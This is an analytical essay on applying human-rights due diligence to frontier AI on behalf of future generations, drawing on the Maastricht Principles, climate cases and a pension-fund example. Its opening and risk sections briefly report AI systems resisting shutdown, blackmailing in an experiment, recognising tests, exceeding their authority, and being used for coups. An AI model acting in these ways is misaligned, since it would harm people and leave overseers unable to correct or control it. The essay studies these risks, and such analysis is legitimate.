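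Other sceptics doubt that an AI would seek power. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into a machine. The usual reply is that a system could resist being switched off without any desire to dominate, because it could not finish its task once it was off.

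The blackmail experiment seems to support this reply, but in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) urge caution about such results. They compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and too readily attributed human abilities to the animals. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may produce blackmail because the scenario resembles their plots.

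Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that organisations will not let an AI system take important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so people should discover serious faults early. Cautious organisations do behave this way, but the argument is weaker if models can recognise a test, and competition may lead some organisations to skip the early stages. The incidents of 2026 could support either side, since they happened during tests but harmed outsiders.

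The contrast with climate science is important in law because the judges in *Urgenda* could use agreed figures to set a percentage cut in emissions. The Dutch government accepted the science. Scientists had measured the rise in greenhouse gases, some of the damage had already occurred, and there was wide agreement that limiting warming to 2°C meant keeping those gases below 450 parts per million. AI has no agreed quantity of this kind, and no one can say how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

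A court hearing a similar case about AI would have to decide a scientific dispute that the Dutch judges could avoid. The dispute is a serious problem for a claimant who has to prove a substantial risk, but less so for one who relies on precaution, which is meant for cases where the evidence is incomplete.

### The cost of delay

Precaution could also do harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, involves some risk. If a regulator demands three more years of tests on a new drug, it may protect some patients from side effects while others die waiting. Slowing AI could similarly delay cures and keep people poor for longer, including people born during the delay.

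The Maastricht Principles are vulnerable to this objection. According to the Commentary, no economic analysis of cost-effectiveness can override the need for precaution when human rights are under threat. That rule is reasonable if precaution only reduces profits. But if precaution delays a new treatment, patients who would die without it also have a right to life, so there may be rights on both sides.

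Under Principle 7 of the Maastricht Principles, restrictions imposed for the sake of future generations must not "impair or nullify" the human rights of present ones. The Dutch court also held that human-rights law must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state. Neither rule specifies how much delay is acceptable.

Nick Bostrom has assessed the harm of delay under two assumptions about whose lives count. His 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* includes everyone who might ever live if humanity spread through space. Delaying that future even slightly would mean that an enormous number of people never lived. But because the future could last for billions of years, he concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

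*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive. All of them will eventually die unless medicine improves greatly, so the paper finds that they should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe in return for faster progress. It still favours a short pause before full deployment in many of its scenarios.

The main reply to the objection is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible risks, if regulators consider its downsides. The reply is less convincing in the earlier example of the 60-year-old patient, who may die before a delayed cure arrives.

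Suppose a ten-year delay would postpone treatments that save five million lives a year, and 50 million people would die as a result. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, about 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If it reduced the chance by only half a point, it would save about 41 million, fewer than would die because of the delay. Nobody knows the number of deaths from a delay or its effect on extinction risk well enough to rely on this comparison.

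This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about long delays, but many precautions don't require them. Restricting what agents can reach during tests, protecting models from theft and paying outsiders to look for faults all take money and some time, but they are unlikely to cause 50 million deaths.

### Extinction

The risk of extinction from AI meets the test for precaution. The harm would be the gravest and most permanent possible, and test results, real incidents and expert warnings together give reasonable grounds for concern.

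An AI catastrophe probably does not yet meet the test for victims, at least as courts have applied similar tests. There is some evidence for the early steps towards extinction, such as AI agents exceeding their authority, but much less for the later ones, in which a system defeats every attempt to stop it and then kills everyone. A tribunal that followed *Teitiota* would also ask whether people could intervene in time, and it would be hard to prove that they could not.

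There is a reasonable argument that even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is too high to accept. Spread over 2022 to 2100, it works out at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated likelihood was more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If that is the limit for 50 deaths, a quarter of that likelihood is hardly acceptable for eight billion. But the regulator had in mind estimates based on engineering evidence, so the comparison depends on how reliable the superforecasters' estimate is.

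Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company has to look for potential human rights impacts as well as actual ones, so its due diligence need not wait for proof in court that an AI catastrophe is foreseeable. This is closer to precaution than to a legal standard of proof. A developer that believes its own leaders' warnings should at least assess the risk.

### Mass-casualty misuse

The case for foreseeability is stronger when people use AI to kill on a large scale, because most of the mechanism is familiar. Pathogens that can kill millions already exist, and some people want to use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993, two years before its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground. The anthrax attack failed, partly because the cult used a harmless strain. An AI system could help a similar group avoid such mistakes.

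Developers have already acted on this possibility. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company claimed to have proof that its model was that dangerous.

Sceptics respond that getting materials and practical laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle to making a weapon than getting information. A 2024 RAND study found that teams planning a biological attack did no better with the chatbots of the time than with the internet alone. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the result is now poor evidence that AI doesn't help, but the practical obstacles remain.

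In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee held that Paraguay should have foreseen the threat that pesticides posed to a farming community, because the harm they could do was well documented. The dangers of pathogens are also well documented, and AI companies test their models for misuse involving pathogens before release. A developer that released a highly capable model without safeguards would therefore probably create a substantial and foreseeable risk, including to children born between the release and an attack. A terrorist's decision to attack would be no defence, because safeguards are meant to guard against such decisions.

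### Lasting loss of political freedom

AI-assisted repression is already happening. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a system that combined data about residents and flagged some of them for investigation. As in *Billy*, existing harm makes further harm more than a theoretical possibility. A company that sells such a system to a police force can foresee that it will be used against people not yet born, since children born next year will grow up under it.

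It is harder to show that the loss of freedom would be permanent. Every past dictatorship has depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and many have fallen when those people refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could avoid this weakness by replacing them with AI systems loyal to itself. The argument is plausible, but no government has yet managed without human cooperation, and dictatorships have also fallen because of wars and economic failure.

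The earlier example, in which governments slowly hand their work to AI until people lose control in the 2150s, requires no coup or malice. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and may listen less when AI provides both. Such a gradual loss of control is also plausible, but it depends on a century of choices by people who could change course.

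The risk is therefore easiest to foresee for people born in the next few decades under governments that already use AI for repression. For people born in 2150, the risk of permanent domination is still a matter for precaution. The case for precaution would be strongest where a company was about to make a design choice that nobody could later reverse.

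## Whether a company can carry out due diligence for people not yet born

A developer about to make an irreversible design choice has good reason to consider people born in 2150, but due diligence was not designed for them. Identifying the harm to them is easier than one might expect, but the developer needs substitutes for consultation and remedy.

### Identifying the harm

The UN Guiding Principles tell companies to look for potential impacts as well as actual ones, but they do not say whether the person at risk must already exist.

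Companies already assess risks to people who do not yet exist. A manufacturer developing an infant formula that will go on sale in two years is making it for babies who have not yet been conceived, and it must still test the formula for contamination. A company therefore has reason to consider a child who will be born while its product is still in use, even without the Maastricht Principles.

Due diligence is harder for the distant future because the company knows what babies eat but not how people will live in 2150. It can still examine its own product for features that would make a harm last. For example, it can check whether a customer could remove the system after depending on it for twenty years, and whether anyone could correct a flaw after the company had closed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall them, because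 anyone may have kept a copy. If people later learn to remove the safeguards, the danger will last as long as somebody has a copy and a computer that can run it.

Engineers can answer most of these questions today. If they find that a harm could last for a century, the company should count everyone who would be alive to suffer it. If the harm is extinction, the company would count only people born before the catastrophe, on the literal reading of Principle 1.

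### Judging how severe it is

Suppose an AI company sells a surveillance system to the government of a country with ten million people. The system identifies anyone who organises against the government, and the police detain them. The government dismisses most of the officers whose work the system now does, so later governments would find it hard to manage without the system.

The impact is severe even if the company counts only living people. Its scale is grave because everyone loses privacy and some lose their liberty. Its scope is ten million people. It is also partly irremediable, since a court cannot give a freed prisoner back ten years of his life.

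Including the people born over the next century, at 150,000 births a year, adds 15 million to the number affected. This increases the scale of the harm as well as its scope, because a woman who is 60 when the system arrives has lived most of her life without it, whereas a child born the following year may live under it for life. The harm also becomes harder to put right once nobody in the country has ever run an independent newspaper or a political party.

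Counting people not yet born may not change the company's priorities. Suppose its other problems are 2,000 contractors who label violent images without psychological support, and a recruitment tool that has wrongly rejected 300,000 disabled applicants. The surveillance system affects far more living people than either. But the ranking changes when a harm falls mainly on later people. The design flaw in the earlier example, which causes people to lose control of their governments in the 2150s, would be near the top of the company's list if it counted everyone, but would not appear if it counted only the living.

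#### When the numbers get too large

Suppose the company also believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that one of its systems will let a small group rule the world for 1,000 years. At 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born under that regime. Multiplying that number by the probability gives 130,000 expected victims, 65 times the number of contractors. If the regime lasted 10,000 years, there would be 650 times as many expected victims as contractors. A company that ranked its risks by expected victims could always put the contractors last by assuming a long enough regime.

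The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the corporate responsibility to respect human rights makes this problem worse, because it advises companies to give severity more weight than likelihood. This is sensible for a chemical plant, whose managers might otherwise ignore an unlikely explosion. But if the number of possible victims has no limit, the same advice lets remote scenarios dominate. Requiring reasonable grounds for concern would exclude the most far-fetched scenarios, though probably not all of them.

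The Guiding Principles do not require a company to multiply scale, scope and irremediability together. They are separate considerations, and any one of them can make an impact severe, which is why torturing a single person is severe. Many companies score each of them in bands, such as one to five. If a company gives the top score for scope to any harm that affects more than a million people, harms to ten million people and to 130 billion receive the same score. Principle 6 forbids giving future lives less value, but this limit does not do so because it applies equally to the living and the unborn.

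The disadvantage of bands is that a harm to two million people scores no lower than a harm to two billion. An alternative is to compare the claims of individuals. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

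Life under a tyranny is much worse than missing some football, so this example doesn't settle the matter. But probability also affects the strength of a claim. Each contractor is very likely to suffer, while each person born under the imagined regime had only a one-in-a-million chance of living under it when the company made its decision. Yet if only this comparison mattered, a company could impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on everyone alive, because each person would have only a weak complaint, even though the company could expect to kill about 8,000 people.

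A company should therefore consider how many people each risk could affect when it ranks its risks, but it should still help the people it is harming now, however many might be harmed in the future. Under the Guiding Principles, a company needs to rank risks only when it cannot deal with them all at once. A large AI developer can afford both counselling for its contractors and safety tests for its models.

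Under Principle 9 of the Maastricht Principles, drafted by Liebenberg and colleagues, the burden of proof becomes "proportionately greater" with the threat. Read literally, this would double the burden if there were twice as many possible victims, which suggests a more additive approach. But the passage concerns how much proof a developer must offer for one activity, not which of several harms the developer should address first.

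### Who speaks for the unborn

The Guiding Principles expect a company to consult the people it may affect. If it cannot, it should consider reasonable alternatives, such as consulting independent experts and human rights defenders. The rule was probably written for places where consultation is too dangerous, but it applies equally well to people not yet born.

Principle 22 of the Maastricht Principles requires states to create independent bodies to represent future generations, and suggests ombudspersons, guardians, trustees and reserved seats in parliament. States must also recognise the bodies that Indigenous Peoples and traditional communities have set up for this purpose. Most countries have no such body for a company to consult.

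Wales has the best-known public office for future generations, a Future Generations Commissioner created by a 2015 law, who advises public bodies and can review their decisions. Those bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new section of the M4 motorway, which the Welsh Government abandoned in 2019. The First Minister gave the cost among the reasons, so it isn't clear how much difference Howe made. The law does not cover private companies. An AI developer could ask the commissioner for an opinion, but the commissioner has no mandate to speak for anyone outside Wales.

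Stronger offices have not lasted long. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commission that could demand time to examine bills, but did not replace the commissioner when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate environmental damage by private companies as well as public bodies. In 2012 the government merged the post into the general ombudsman's office and reduced its powers. These are only two cases, but they suggest that politicians may not tolerate a guardian who can seriously obstruct them.

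Technical experts are better able than young people to find a flaw in an AI system, but nobody has chosen them to represent anyone, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to.

Another method is to ask ordinary people to represent future generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, while others planned from the present. The first group was more willing to take on difficult long-term projects. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and participants may have behaved as they thought the organisers wanted.

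A company can also create its own guardian. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust has more power over Anthropic than the Welsh commissioner has over any public body. But its remit is the long-term benefit of humanity in general, so the trustees must decide how much weight to give people born in 2150, and outsiders can do little to check how they decide.

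None of these representatives can consent on behalf of the unborn. Villagers may accept a dam in return for better houses, and their agreement can change what the builder may do. Nobody can make such a bargain for the people of 2150, so their representative should only look for risks, object to them and make the company answer in public. To do this, she needs access to test results, a budget the company does not control and freedom to publish. Even without knowing what people in 2150 will want, she can object to a flaw they could never correct.

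### Preventing the harm

Under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot make up for harming some people by helping others. A mining company that poisons a river does not meet its responsibility by building a hospital in the next valley, because the people drinking the water still have a complaint. The same rule applies between generations. Cures for people in 2150 would not excuse an AI company that mistreats its contractors today. Nor could the company justify leaving later people under a government they cannot remove because it had cured diseases for people alive now.

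AI developers often justify the dangers of their work by its expected benefits. Those benefits are a good reason to want the technology, but due diligence does not allow a developer to subtract them from the harm. It is less clear how this rule applies when the same people would receive both the benefits and the harm. A patient can weigh the risks and benefits of an operation before accepting it, but people born in 2150 cannot do this before the company acts. The safest approach is to seek a design that keeps the benefit and removes the risk, even if it costs more.

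Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which normally means not harming people. This makes due diligence more cautious than a full comparison of harms and benefits. A company that postpones a new medical AI does not violate the rights of patients the system would have saved, because it did not owe them the invention. Its due diligence therefore counts the deaths that a release might cause, but not those that a delay might cause. However, the company may violate patients' rights if it suddenly withdraws a system that hospitals already depend on.

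This asymmetry is reasonable for one company, but less so for a whole industry. Governments also have a duty to fulfil the right to health, so a minister considering a ten-year ban on new AI systems has to think about the patients who would die waiting.

Due diligence also requires a company to keep checking that its precautions work. That is difficult over 120 years, because few companies survive that long. A developer's promise to monitor its system would not help after the developer had gone bankrupt, so it should prefer precautions that do not depend on its survival. For example, if it sells a system to a government, it could give the licence an expiry date and require the government to keep enough trained staff to run the service without AI.

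### Putting it right

A company cannot yet remedy a harm that will not begin until the 2150s, and the company may no longer exist by then.

The Maastricht Principles deal with this partly by making remedies available earlier. Future people count as victims once they face a substantial and foreseeable risk, so their representatives can ask a court to stop the dangerous activity. Principle 32 also provides for temporary measures while the case continues. These remedies are in effect preventive, but they have the practical advantage that someone can bring a case before the damage occurs.

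If prevention fails, Principle 35 allows compensation in kind or in money "committed to victims". Somebody would have to keep the money safe until it was needed. Many countries already require the owners of nuclear plants to save for dismantling them and storing the waste, and an AI developer could pay into a similar fund. But nobody can estimate the cost of giving people back control of their government the way engineers can estimate the cost of dismantling a reactor. The fund might do more good if it paid for people to maintain the skills they would need to replace the AI system.

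Principle 36 also entitles victims to the truth about what happened. A developer can prepare for this now at little expense by depositing its safety tests and internal warnings with an archive, so that people in 2150 can find out what the developer knew.

If a company caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue it or receive a remedy. The prospect of paying damages, which usually makes companies more careful, is therefore a weaker incentive here. Even a disaster that killed a tenth of the population would produce claims far larger than any company could pay, so the responsible company's shareholders would lose no more than they would in a disaster just large enough to bankrupt it.

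The law can respond by penalising the risk itself. A drunk driver commits an offence even if he hits no one. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. This would give companies a reason to reduce catastrophic risks while people could still sue them. But it would do nothing if the first serious accident was itself the catastrophe.

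### The drafters' case for Principle 25

Under Principle 25, a company should make a policy commitment to future generations and carry out due diligence. The drafters' Commentary adds that due diligence should include consulting representatives of future generations and getting advice from experts. How much a company must do depends on its size, its industry and the severity of the harm it might cause, so a company building frontier AI would have to do far more than a small firm that uses a chatbot.

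The Commentary states that due diligence covers impacts on "present and future generations" and cites the Guiding Principles in support, though they never mention future generations. The drafters may be right that a standard covering potential impacts should include people not yet born, but this is their interpretation.

They also argue that companies must treat respect for human rights as a legal obligation, because states have to ensure that companies respect those rights. This goes too far, because even if a state has a duty to ban a dangerous product, a manufacturer cannot violate the ban until the state passes it.

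In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in a case about toxic waste that the trading company Trafigura had sent to Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire. According to the Commentary, the court said that companies, notably multinational ones, are also responsible for respecting human rights. It still held the state responsible for the violations.

The Commentary relies too heavily on *Vedanta v. Lungowe*, a British case from 2019. Zambian farmers said that a copper mine had polluted their water, and they sued the local subsidiary that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court decided only that the farmers had an arguable case, which could go ahead in England, but the Commentary says the court held that Vedanta had assumed a duty of care. The parties later settled, so no judge decided whether Vedanta was liable.

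The Commentary's examples for Principle 25 are about toxic waste, mining, smelting and farming. None of them concerns AI.

### La Oroya v. Peru

The drafters' main example of due diligence across generations comes from La Oroya, a town of about 33,000 people in the Peruvian Andes. An American company opened a smelter there in 1922. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the smelter produced 99 per cent of the town's air pollutants. In 1999 the health ministry found 17.5 times as much lead in the air as an American standard allowed. In 2005 it tested 788 local children and found that 99.9 per cent had too much lead in their blood.

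The Peruvian state had nationalised the smelter in 1974 and sold it in 1997 to Doe Run Peru, an affiliate of an American company. Doe Run took over most of a ten-year plan to clean up the site. By 2004 the most expensive part, a sulphuric acid plant, was 7.4 per cent complete. The government extended the deadline in 2006 and again in 2009, after Doe Run ran short of money and stopped work. The plan expired in 2010 with the plant unfinished. In 2022 Doe Run's creditors agreed to transfer the smelter to its workers, who restarted it in October 2023.

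The smelter has had four owners in about a century, and the last two inherited pollution that others had caused. This history is a reason to doubt that one AI company will look after people in the 2150s.

In November 2023, the court held that Peru had violated the rights of 80 residents by failing to supervise the smelter. Of those residents, 57 were children at some point during the period it considered. The judges said that companies should continually assess the risks they pose to human rights and respond according to their resources, though companies do not have to guarantee results. But the court has jurisdiction only over states, so its orders bind Peru and not Doe Run.

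The judgment also cites the Maastricht Principles, less than ten months after their adoption. It quotes Principle 7 to explain what protecting "the rights of future generations" requires of states. This is a significant endorsement by an international court, but the quoted passage is about living children, and the court did not find that Peru had violated the rights of anyone unborn.

The Commentary says that the judges required a "stricter due diligence process" where a company's operations present a significant risk to human rights, especially when the risk affects later generations. The judgment is narrower. It requires states to demand a stricter process when a company's pollution poses a high risk to children's rights, so the duty falls on states and protects people who are already alive.

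In that passage, the court was quoting a 2013 general comment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which may be more useful for AI than the judgment itself. The comment applies to any business whose operations create a high risk for children, so a government could use it to justify stricter due diligence for AI developers without deciding whether the unborn have rights.

The court's remedies would help some unborn people too. PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Rules Peru Violated Right to a Healthy Environment* (2024) reports that the court awarded each identified victim between $30,000 and $65,000. The court also ordered Peru to restore the damaged ecosystems and monitor the air, water and soil. A child born in La Oroya in 2040 will not receive any of the money, but she will benefit if the government cleans the soil. Two years after the ruling, AIDA, an environmental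 law organisation that represented the victims, reported minimal progress and blamed a lack of political will. AIDA is not neutral, but its account is consistent with Peru's earlier record of missed deadlines.

### Milieudefensie v. Shell

In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut the net emissions of its whole business, including those of its customers, by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The judges used the UN Guiding Principles to work out what Shell's own duty of care under Dutch law required.

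Dutch law allows an organisation to sue on behalf of a group whose interests are similar enough to consider together. The court let Milieudefensie speak for present and future Dutch residents but not for the whole world, because climate change will affect people around the world at different times and in different ways. For the same reason, it did not let ActionAid, a charity that works mainly in developing countries, join the case. The case therefore covered Dutch people not yet born but left out people elsewhere who are likely to suffer badly from climate change.

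If a Dutch court followed this reasoning in a case about extinction from AI, it might allow an organisation to represent everyone in the world, because extinction would affect them all in much the same way. A gradual loss of political control would vary from country to country, so a claim about it would probably have to be national.

The 2024 appeal ruling overturned the order. Shell emphasises that the court rejected all of Milieudefensie's claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) emphasises that Shell still has a duty to reduce its emissions. Both are correct, because the court accepted that human rights influence what a company owes others under Dutch law but would not set a percentage for the reduction.

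The appeal court also doubted that an order would achieve much, because if Shell stopped selling fuel bought from other companies, those companies could sell it to someone else. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that a competitor would build a dangerous system if they didn't. The argument is weaker for a developer that is well ahead of its competitors, since holding back would at least give other people time to prepare. It is also no excuse under the Guiding Principles, which require a company to avoid causing harm whatever its competitors do.

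Milieudefensie appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* (Clark, 2026) reports that the hearing was billed as the first time a country's highest court would consider a company's responsibility to curb its emissions. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). The court had not ruled by the start of October 2026. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an opinion from the court's Advocate General, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

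Milieudefensie has started a second case, over Shell's plans to produce more gas without reducing its oil production. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell over announced plans* (2026) reports Milieudefensie's claim that Shell has an interest in 700 untapped oil and gas fields. An order not to develop a particular field would not require the court to set a percentage for emissions cuts. People suing an AI company could similarly ask a court to forbid the release of a particular model until outsiders had tested it, since no one could calculate how much the company should reduce its catastrophic risk.

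### Due diligence laws and guidance on AI

Existing due diligence laws do not address future generations separately. Neither the French law of 2017 nor the German law of 2021 mentions people not yet born.

The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 and weakened it in early 2026, before companies had to comply. It will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that turnover in the EU. The largest American AI developers may well qualify. The directive's list of protected rights does not include any rights of future generations. When a company judges how severe an impact is, it must consider how many individuals may be affected, which could be read to include people born later.

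The 2026 changes also removed the directive's most forward-looking part, the duty to adopt a plan for the transition to a climate-neutral economy. For AI, it may matter more that the directive covers a company's own operations and some of the distribution of its products, but not what customers do with them. A developer might therefore argue that it does not have to assess how a terrorist could use its model.

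The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, last updated in 2023, are recommendations from governments to companies. They quote the standard definition of sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, but their chapter on human rights does not mention future generations. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI, published in February 2026, explains how to apply the Guidelines to AI and does not create a separate duty to the unborn.

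The UN's advice to AI companies has the same limit. Its human rights office runs a project called B-Tech, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In 2023 the project published a list of generative AI's human rights risks that has a section on children but none on future generations. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported in 2025 on how governments and companies should buy and use AI. It also applied the Guiding Principles as they stand.

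The UN has set a higher standard for its own agencies. Its 2022 principles on their use of AI call on them to continuously assess the technology's effects and act on any harm, "including on future generations". The UN could reasonably ask the same of the companies that build the systems.

The EU's AI Act, the law most relevant to an AI catastrophe, does not rely on the rights of future generations. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show they comply, lists loss of human control and help with biological weapons among those risks. A developer that took these duties seriously would do much of what Principle 25 requires with respect to the next few decades. But neither the Act nor the code requires it to consider whether people in 2150 could still correct its mistakes.

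## What counting the unborn changes for an investor in frontier AI

Shareholders can ask a developer whether people in 2150 could still correct its mistakes, even where no law requires the developer to consider this. Suppose a British pension fund manages £20 billion for 150,000 bus and train workers. It owns £30 million of shares in a listed cloud company that rents computing power to AI developers. It has also put £40 million into a private fund, a professionally managed pool of money invested in companies not listed on a stock exchange. The private fund's only asset is 1 per cent of a frontier AI developer. The pension fund supplied a tenth of the private fund's money, so it indirectly owns 0.1 per cent of the developer.

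### How the fund is involved

The pension fund does not itself cause any harm done by the developer's systems. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it is directly linked to that harm through both investments, so it must use what leverage it has. It would contribute to the harm if, for example, it told the private fund's manager to press for a release before the safety tests were finished.

In *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights warned that an investor who fails to use its leverage over an ongoing harm may come to contribute to it. In the earlier example of the surveillance system, the police are already detaining people, so a passive shareholder runs this risk. The warning is harder to apply to a design flaw that hurts nobody until the 2150s, because that harm has not started. The victim's date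 of birth is irrelevant, so a child born next year under the surveillance system is in the same position as her parents.

Investors can also reach the developer less directly, but still substantially, by owning shares in a cloud company. Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Most pension funds that track an index of large American companies therefore already have an interest in a frontier developer. A cloud company could write safety conditions into its contracts, but it earns more when its customers train bigger models, so its shareholders would have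 to push it to do so.

### Counting only living people

The pension fund's trustees first list the harms. The developer could lose control of a system within the next few decades, and in the worst case everyone would die. Terrorists could use a model to design a pandemic virus. The developer also sells the surveillance system and employs the 2,000 contractors from the earlier example, who label violent images.

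Extinction ranks first because it would kill everyone, including all 150,000 members of the fund. The virus ranks second, the surveillance system third and the contractors' working conditions fourth. Forecasters disagree widely about how likely extinction is, but the ranking gives more weight to severity than to likelihood.

The youngest member of the pension fund is 20 and will be 94 in 2100, so the trustees look ahead to about the end of the century. The private fund's manager has a much shorter horizon, because such funds usually aim to sell their investments and return the money after about ten years.

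The trustees then consult the contractors' union, exiles from the country that bought the surveillance system, and security specialists. The Working Group advises investors not to rely only on companies' reports of their own consultations. It cites a group of British local-authority pension funds that went directly to the affected communities after mining dams collapsed in Brazil.

With a 0.1 per cent stake, the trustees can't give the developer orders. They have more influence over the private fund's manager, especially before they hand over the money. The Working Group suggests that pension funds question managers about human rights before hiring them and put requirements in the contract. A manager with a seat on a company's board can then press for a plan to deal with the harms. The trustees ask for outside testing before each release, better protection against theft of the models, an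 end to sales to that police force, and counselling for the contractors.

They publish the list of risks, their requests and the results. The Working Group considers it best practice to publish results even when the investor has failed. Few investors come close to this. Of 400 financial institutions assessed in 2022, fewer than 3 per cent disclosed how they look for human rights risks in what they finance.

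If the developer keeps refusing outside tests, the trustees consider selling their shares. They must first ask whether selling would do harm, since the buyer may not ask for any tests. Selling can also take time. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell most of their shares, and those with more than 0.5 per cent of the company had to wait up to a year. A private fund with 1 per cent would have been in the second group.

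### Adding people not yet born

The trustees now reconsider the same decisions, counting people not yet born. Extinction and the virus stay at the top. Counting the unborn makes extinction somewhat worse, but on the literal reading of the Maastricht Principles, only people born before the catastrophe count.

The main change is a new entry, the design flaw that would cause people to lose control of their governments in the 2150s. It ranks third because it could affect many countries and nobody could correct it afterwards. The surveillance system also becomes more serious. Some trustees might still rank the surveillance system above the flaw, because it is already hurting people and the flaw may never take effect.

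| Decision | Counting only living people | Adding people not yet born |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | Extinction, a pandemic virus, the surveillance system, harm to contractors | The same, plus the design flaw that takes effect in the 2150s |
| Ranking | In the order above | Extinction and the virus still lead, and the flaw enters third |
| Time horizon | About 2100 | As long as the harm could last |
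| Consultation | The contractors' union, exiles, security specialists | The same, plus engineers who look for irreversible choices and someone to speak for later people |
| Requests to the company | Outside tests, protection against theft, an end to the police sales, counselling | The same, plus licences that expire and a workable way for governments to replace the system |
| Disclosure | Risks, requests and results | The same, plus the time horizon, any discount rate and who spoke for later people |
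| When to consider leaving | After repeated refusals | Also when the company is about to make a choice that nobody could reverse |

The last row matters because an investor has no leverage over a decision that nobody can undo. The developer's engineers may finalize the flawed design in 2030, while the private fund still owns its shares. If the trustees wait until the developer has refused three times, the system may already be in use.

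The extra work is affordable. If a hundred pension funds each paid £10,000 a year, they would have £1 million a year for a panel of engineers and a representative of future generations. The panel would also need the developer to share its test results, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Discounting money and discounting lives

The flaw's place in the ranking depends on whether the trustees discount later harms. Discounting at 3 per cent a year means dividing a future amount by 1.03 for every year until it occurs. There are 74 years between 2026 and 2100, so the weight of a harm in 2100 is:

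1 ÷ 1.03⁷⁴ ≈ 0.11

A harm 74 years away keeps about 11 per cent of its weight when discounted at 3 per cent a year, and only about 0.7 per cent when discounted at 7 per cent. The US government recommended both rates to its regulators in 2003.

Discounting has little effect on the first ranking. An extinction in 2045 keeps 57 per cent of its weight at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 28 per cent at 7 per cent, so it still ranks far ahead of anything else on the list. Discounting changes the second ranking much more. At 7 per cent, ten million people who lose their political freedom in 2155 count for about as much as 1,600 people who lose it today, and so would matter less than the 2,000 contractors.

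Principle 6(e) of the Maastricht Principles, as Liebenberg and colleagues drafted it, lists discounting as an example of the discrimination it forbids. The ban covers "other duty bearers" as well as states, so an investor who accepted the Principles could not use discounting to give the flaw a lower priority.

The trustees can still discount money. If they invest £1 million at 3 per cent above inflation, it will grow to about £8.9 million by 2100. A fund that expects to owe £8.9 million in 2100 therefore needs only £1 million now, and the pensioner of 2100 still receives the full amount. Pension funds do this calculation for every member's pension. Lives don't grow in this way, because saving one person today does not produce nine people in 2100.

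Principle 6(e) also refers to discounting "burdens", which could include a bill for cleaning up pollution. Read literally, it would require a company to save £8.9 million today for a bill of £8.9 million in 2100. It is more sensible to read the principle as a rule about lives and rights, and to let the company save the smaller sum as long as it sets the money aside.

Economists who advise governments often build a discount rate from two parts:

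r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to someone as she gets richer. Their product reflects the assumption that later people will be richer and so will need the money less. The remaining term, δ, is any discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later.

The first part does not obviously apply to the right to life, since a rich woman's death is no less serious than a poor woman's. It also assumes that growth will continue, but a catastrophe from AI could leave later people poorer than we are.

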